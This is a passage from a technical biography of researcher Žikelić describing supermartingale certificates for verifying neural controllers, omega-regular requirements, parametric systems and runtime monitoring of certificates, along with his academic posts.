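The paper also gives much larger gains for λ = 100 and λ = 1,000, with the same γ, L_V and Δ, but the nine-room environment cannot produce these gains. Distances there, measured as the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences, are at most 6, so a function with L_V = 5 can rise by at most 30. More generally, N cannot exceed the number of steps from the start to the nearest danger. The new bound therefore helps most when danger is far away and helps little in a narrow passage.

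### What held the method back

The main obstacle was the size of the grid. With 100 points along each axis, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 points, while a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. Lechner and colleagues acknowledged in the stability paper that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the dimension, and suggested using a finer grid only where necessary. All the control experiments in these three papers had two-dimensional states, whereas even a simple model of a flying drone has several positions, angles and speeds.

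Proving higher probabilities also requires finer grids. In the pendulum task, the starting region was only 0.3 from the nearest unsafe states. Proving 90% requires V to rise from at most 1 to at least 10 over that distance, so L_V must be at least 30. Proving 99% requires V to reach at least 100, so L_V must be at least 330. V is at most 1 at a starting state and never negative, so it cannot fall by more than 1 from there, and the margin τK must be less than 1. Since K is larger than L_V, the distance τ must be below 1/30 in the first case and below 1/330 in the second. The other Lipschitz constants make the actual requirement stricter. A method that avoided such steep certificates, or computed tighter bounds on their slopes, could prove higher probabilities without a finer grid.

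The guarantees also apply only to a mathematical model of the system. The verifier requires the system's dynamics, a Lipschitz constant for them, and the exact distribution of the disturbances. If a real robot has more friction or meets stronger gusts than the model includes, the proved probability may not hold. The proofs also treat the controller as a continuous function of real numbers, although rounding can invalidate such results, according to the first paper in this series. In his research statement, Žikelić notes that work on controller synthesis typically assumes a model of the system. One of the future goals he lists is reinforcement learning that produces certificates from data alone.

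## Faculty posts at Singapore Management University and Nanyang Technological University (2024–2026)

Žikelić joined the School of Computing and Information Systems at Singapore Management University (SMU) as an assistant professor in January 2024, and SMU's CV for him still listed this post in February 2026. By September 2026 he had moved to Nanyang Technological University (NTU). *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026), dated that month, acknowledges an NTU start-up grant and notes that he did part of the work at SMU.

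At SMU he taught undergraduate courses on the mathematical foundations of computing and on heuristic search. He also built a research group and, on its *Openings* page, invited applications from PhD students and from visitors who could stay at least six months. In 2024 he won a Ministry of Education grant of S$90,244 for research on formal methods for probabilistic systems. His paper at the 2024 Formal Methods symposium, on checking programs against requirements written in temporal logic, won a distinguished paper award, and ISTA named his thesis outstanding the same year. In 2025 his paper on PolyQEnt won a distinguished tool paper award. PolyQEnt automatically turns conditions on polynomial certificates into constraints for a solver, and much of his work relies on this step.

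### Repairing a controller without a model

The learner-verifier loop from his doctorate needs a full model of the system. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) examines what is possible without one. It assumes that the system is deterministic and can be run, and that its unsafe states and goal are known but its dynamics are not. It starts with an already trained controller and certificate, either of which may be wrong.

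Yu and colleagues monitor the certificate as well as the system, because running the controller and collecting the runs that fail is not enough. No finite run can show that a system will never settle down, and this kind of test detects a crash only after it has happened, even though a car speeding towards a wall is already in danger.

For safety, the certificate is a barrier function B. It is at least 0 in every starting state and below 0 in every unsafe state, and wherever B is at least 0 it satisfies

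rate of change of B + B ≥ 0.

So B can fall, but never faster than its current value. After time t it is still at least e^(−t) times its starting value, so it never drops below zero and the run never reaches an unsafe state. The monitor estimates the rate of change from two successive observations. If B goes from 2 to 1.7 in a tenth of a second, the rate is −3. Adding the earlier value of B, 2, gives −1, and the monitor gives a warning while the system is still safe. Another version estimates the time left before a violation and gives a warning if there is too little.

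The states that triggered the warnings become new training data for both networks, and the process repeats until the monitor finds no more violations. On two control tasks, this raised the safety rate of controllers produced by a leading method. The monitor checks only the states that the runs visit, so the method doesn't prove that a controller is correct. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing correctness in this setting requires further assumptions about the dynamics.

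### Requirements that never end

A hospital robot may have to deliver meals from the kitchen to a ward again and again without ever entering the stairwell. A reach-avoid specification cannot express this task because it ends once the robot reaches its target. The task can be written as an omega-regular specification, which is a requirement on infinite runs that a finite automaton can express. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a run step by step.

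Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, introduced a certificate that proves that such a requirement holds with at least a given probability. This requires memory as well as the robot's position, because a robot in the corridor should sometimes head for the kitchen and sometimes for the ward. The automaton supplies that memory. It can have one state for "must collect", one for "must deliver", one that it enters briefly after each delivery, and one that it enters for good if the robot goes into the stairwell. The product of the system and the automaton is a larger system whose states are pairs, such as (corridor, must deliver). The requirement is then that the run visits the "just delivered" state infinitely often. A classical result guarantees a suitable automaton for every omega-regular specification,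 though some automata have to guess. For example, to check that a machine eventually stays cool for good, the automaton guesses when the machine has become permanently cool.

The certificate consists of two functions on the product, together with an invariant. The safety function is a repulsing supermartingale, the tool from Žikelić's 2016 internship, and its forbidden states are those from which the automaton can no longer accept the run. If it starts at or below a negative number η, falls on average by at least ε per step, and always changes by an amount within an interval of length M, the probability that it ever reaches 0 is at most

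exp(8ηε/M²).

The liveness function is nonnegative and falls by a fixed amount in expectation at each step outside the accepting states. It may rise by a limited amount at those states. After each visit to an accepting state, it therefore works like a ranking supermartingale, so the run returns to an accepting state with probability 1 unless the safety function reaches 0 first. The two functions must also be based on the same choices where the automaton is nondeterministic.

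In the paper's main example, a random walk starts between 2 and 3, moves each time by a uniformly random amount between −2 and 1, and gets stuck if it passes 100. The requirement is to be at 0 or below infinitely often. With x − 100 as the safety function, η = −97, ε = 1/2 and M = 3, so the probability of failure is at most exp(−388/9), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. For a very similar walk, Žikelić's 2022 tool had proved a success probability of only 0.88 with quadratic functions. The linear function gives a much stronger result here because the theorem converts it into an exponential bound.

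The definition is seriously limited, however, because the safety function must keep falling by ε on average for as long as the run stays safe. A run may stay safe forever, so the function cannot have a lower bound. This suits the walk, which drifts towards minus infinity. But the hospital robot stays inside a building, where every polynomial in its position has a lower bound, so it has no polynomial certificate of this kind. Requiring only that the safety function not rise on average, as with the indicators from 2022, would avoid the problem. The paper's experiments used random walks.

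Henzinger and colleagues proved that their certificate is sound, but not that one exists for every true claim. In *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, Kura and Unno (2025) studied requirements that hold with probability 1. One of their certificates uses probability distributions as values instead of numbers, and it exists for every Markov chain (a stochastic system without free choices) that meets such a requirement. This includes the walk with equal odds, which the liveness function in Henzinger and colleagues' certificate cannot handle, for the same reason that the walk has no ranking supermartingale.

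In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) then achieved completeness for systems with countably many states, using ordinary numbers as values. Their certificates cover every omega-regular requirement that holds with probability 1. For lower probabilities, they are complete up to an arbitrarily small error. In theory this goes well beyond the 2025 certificate, but it does not establish completeness for Žikelić's control problems, which have uncountably many states because positions and speeds are real numbers.

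Žikelić has also worked on requirements about a whole population, such as a swarm of robots. In his December 2025 research statement, he contrasts "the probability of ever being unsafe is at most 0.01%" with "at every time, the probability of being unsafe is at most 0.01%". A system with an independent 0.01% risk at each step meets the second requirement, but over 100,000 steps more than 99.99% of its runs are unsafe at least once. With S. Akshay and others, he developed automated methods for requirements of the second kind in finite-state systems, and in 2025 extended them to omega-regular requirements.

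### Systems with unknown parameters

Most of these certificates require exact probabilities, but engineers often know a failure rate or the share of lost messages only within a range. Žikelić and Kaushik Mallik, of the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid, add the unknown number to the system's state and keep it constant during each run. They call this parameter flattening and prove that the enlarged system meets a requirement exactly when the original system meets it for every value in the range. Existing certificates then apply to the enlarged system, with V depending on both the state and the parameter.

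The controller may also depend on the parameter. The algorithm produces it as a formula into which one can substitute the parameter's actual value, so the guarantee may rely on someone measuring the parameter before the controller starts.

In their example, a point starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. At each step the controller pushes it forward by up to 0.6, an unknown constant u shifts it, and a random amount between −0.75 and 0.25 is added. If the point falls below 0, it gets stuck. The tool proves that a constant push of 0.6 works for every u from 0.25 to 0.5. This case is easy because even the worst random draw moves the point forward by at least 0.1. To map the whole range, the algorithm divides it into boxes. For each box it tries to prove either that some controller succeeds or that every controller misses the target with probability at least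 0.1. If both attempts fail, it cuts the box in half and tries again.

Mallik and Žikelić tested three versions of this problem with two solvers and a 15-minute limit. In two versions, the faster solver classified at least 87.5% of the parameter range within three minutes. In the third, it classified 85% in 91 seconds but did not reach 87.5% within the limit. These results show that the idea works, but they don't show that it scales, because the system has only one position variable.

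### Checking a certificate on the real system

Even with unknown parameters, the proof assumes that the model has the right form, so it may not hold for the real machine. To address this, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (October 2026), by Giacobbe, Henzinger, Žikelić and two others, presents a way to test a certificate while the system runs. The earlier repair method could detect a violation from one step because its systems had no randomness. In a stochastic system, the certificate only has to decrease on average, so a single increase doesn't prove a violation.

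Their example is a robot that starts at distance 10 from its target and stops once the distance is at most 1. Each step takes it 0.01 forwards or, if it slips, 0.01 backwards. On flat ground it slips with probability 1/4, so the distance x changes on average by

3/4 × (−0.01) + 1/4 × (+0.01) = −0.005.

If the model contains only flat ground, x is a ranking supermartingale and the robot reaches its target with probability 1. But suppose the real ground slopes between distances 7 and 3 and is steepest at 5, where the probability of slipping rises to 1/4 + a, with a measuring the steepness. The average change there is −0.005 + 0.02a, which is +0.01 when a = 0.75. The robot then slips every time it reaches 5 and can never get past it, although the proof for the model gave it a probability of 1 of reaching the target.

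The monitor works like a gambler who bets that the certificate is wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and gives each step a score, which for the robot is

W = (change in x + 0.005)/0.02.

A forward step scores −1/4 and a slip scores +3/4, so the average score on flat ground is 0. Before each step the monitor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, and after the step it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW, where W is the step's score. With λ = 1/2, this factor is 0.875 for a forward step and 1.375 for a slip. The average factor on flat ground is 1. At the steepest point with a = 0.25, where the robot slips half the time, the average factor is 1.125 and the wealth tends to grow.

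The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for an accepted false-alarm probability of δ = 0.05. As long as the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can make the wealth rise on average, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. Since it starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, by the same argument as for reach-avoid certificates. This bound covers the entire run, however long it lasts. A poor betting strategy can delay or prevent an alarm, but it doesn't weaken the bound.

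How soon an alarm comes depends on the size of the violation. If the average score stays at or above ε, a suitable fixed stake on the whole starting wealth raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

(8/ε²) × ln(1/(δγ))

steps. For ε = 0.1 and δ = γ = 0.05, this is about 4,800 steps, and halving ε makes it four times as long. The monitor also needs to know in advance how far the certificate could fall in one step. For the robot, the step length gives a tight limit, which allows division by 0.02. If the monitor knew only that x cannot be negative, it would have to divide by about 5 in the middle of the slope. The scores would be 250 times smaller and the formula would give 62,500 times as many steps.

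In practice, the monitor sets its stakes by predicting the next score from earlier ones. Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of weighting them. They tested these on artificial processes, three standard control systems, and 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates from other researchers, with 50 runs in each setting. The table shows the average percentage of runs in which the monitor raised an alarm after the team changed the conditions.

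| Systems | All scores weighted equally | Recent scores favoured | Scores from nearby states favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial processes | 62.2% | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| Control systems | 29.7% | 28.2% | 83.8% |
| Neural controllers | 10.7% | 10.8% | 43.1% |

Favouring nearby states helps most when the certificate fails only in some places. In a heating system that had lost 8% of its heating power, this method raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, while the other two never did. All three methods often missed small violations. When another controller lost 5% of its strength, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but no method raised an alarm in more than 19 of 50 runs. When the loss was 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run.

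The figures for neural controllers warrant some caution because the team slowed those systems down to get longer runs, which gave the monitor more time to gather evidence.

An alarm also does not mean that the robot will fail. On the gentlest slope in the tests, with a = 0.0625, the distance falls by 0.00375 per step on average at the steepest point. This breaks the certificate's condition, but the robot still reaches its target with probability 1. Nor does the absence of an alarm prove that the certificate is valid. The monitor is therefore a partial answer to the objection about models, since it gives statistical evidence of a mismatch with a controlled rate of false alarms. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the response to an alarm, such as repairing the controller, to future work.

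### Views on learned systems

Žikelić explains the purpose of this research in his statements of December 2024 and December 2025. In the first, he argues that many learned models come without guarantees and are hard to interpret, and that errors in areas such as driving and healthcare can be fatal. He wants methods that help a learning algorithm find a correct model and then prove that the model is correct. He thinks learning can fit controllers to extremely complicated environments and already produces promising ones, while formal methods provide the missing guarantee.

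In the 2025 statement, Žikelić adds systems with several agents as a separate aim. He wants to find out whether supermartingale certificates can give guarantees for stochastic games with infinitely many states. This is harder than controlling one agent, because a certificate that falls on average under one agent's choices may rise when another agent acts against the first.

Both statements also include his goal of reinforcement learning that produces certificates, and NTU now lists safe reinforcement learning with provable guarantees among his research topics. This aim involves some tension, because a proof without a model of the system would still need assumptions about it, such as a limit on how abruptly its behaviour changes.

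In the 2025 statement, he acknowledges that automated methods for probabilistic programs mostly handle academic examples, and he attributes this to the need to analyse each program all at once. His published statements cover the correctness and safety of software and autonomous systems, not AI policy or the wider risks of AI.
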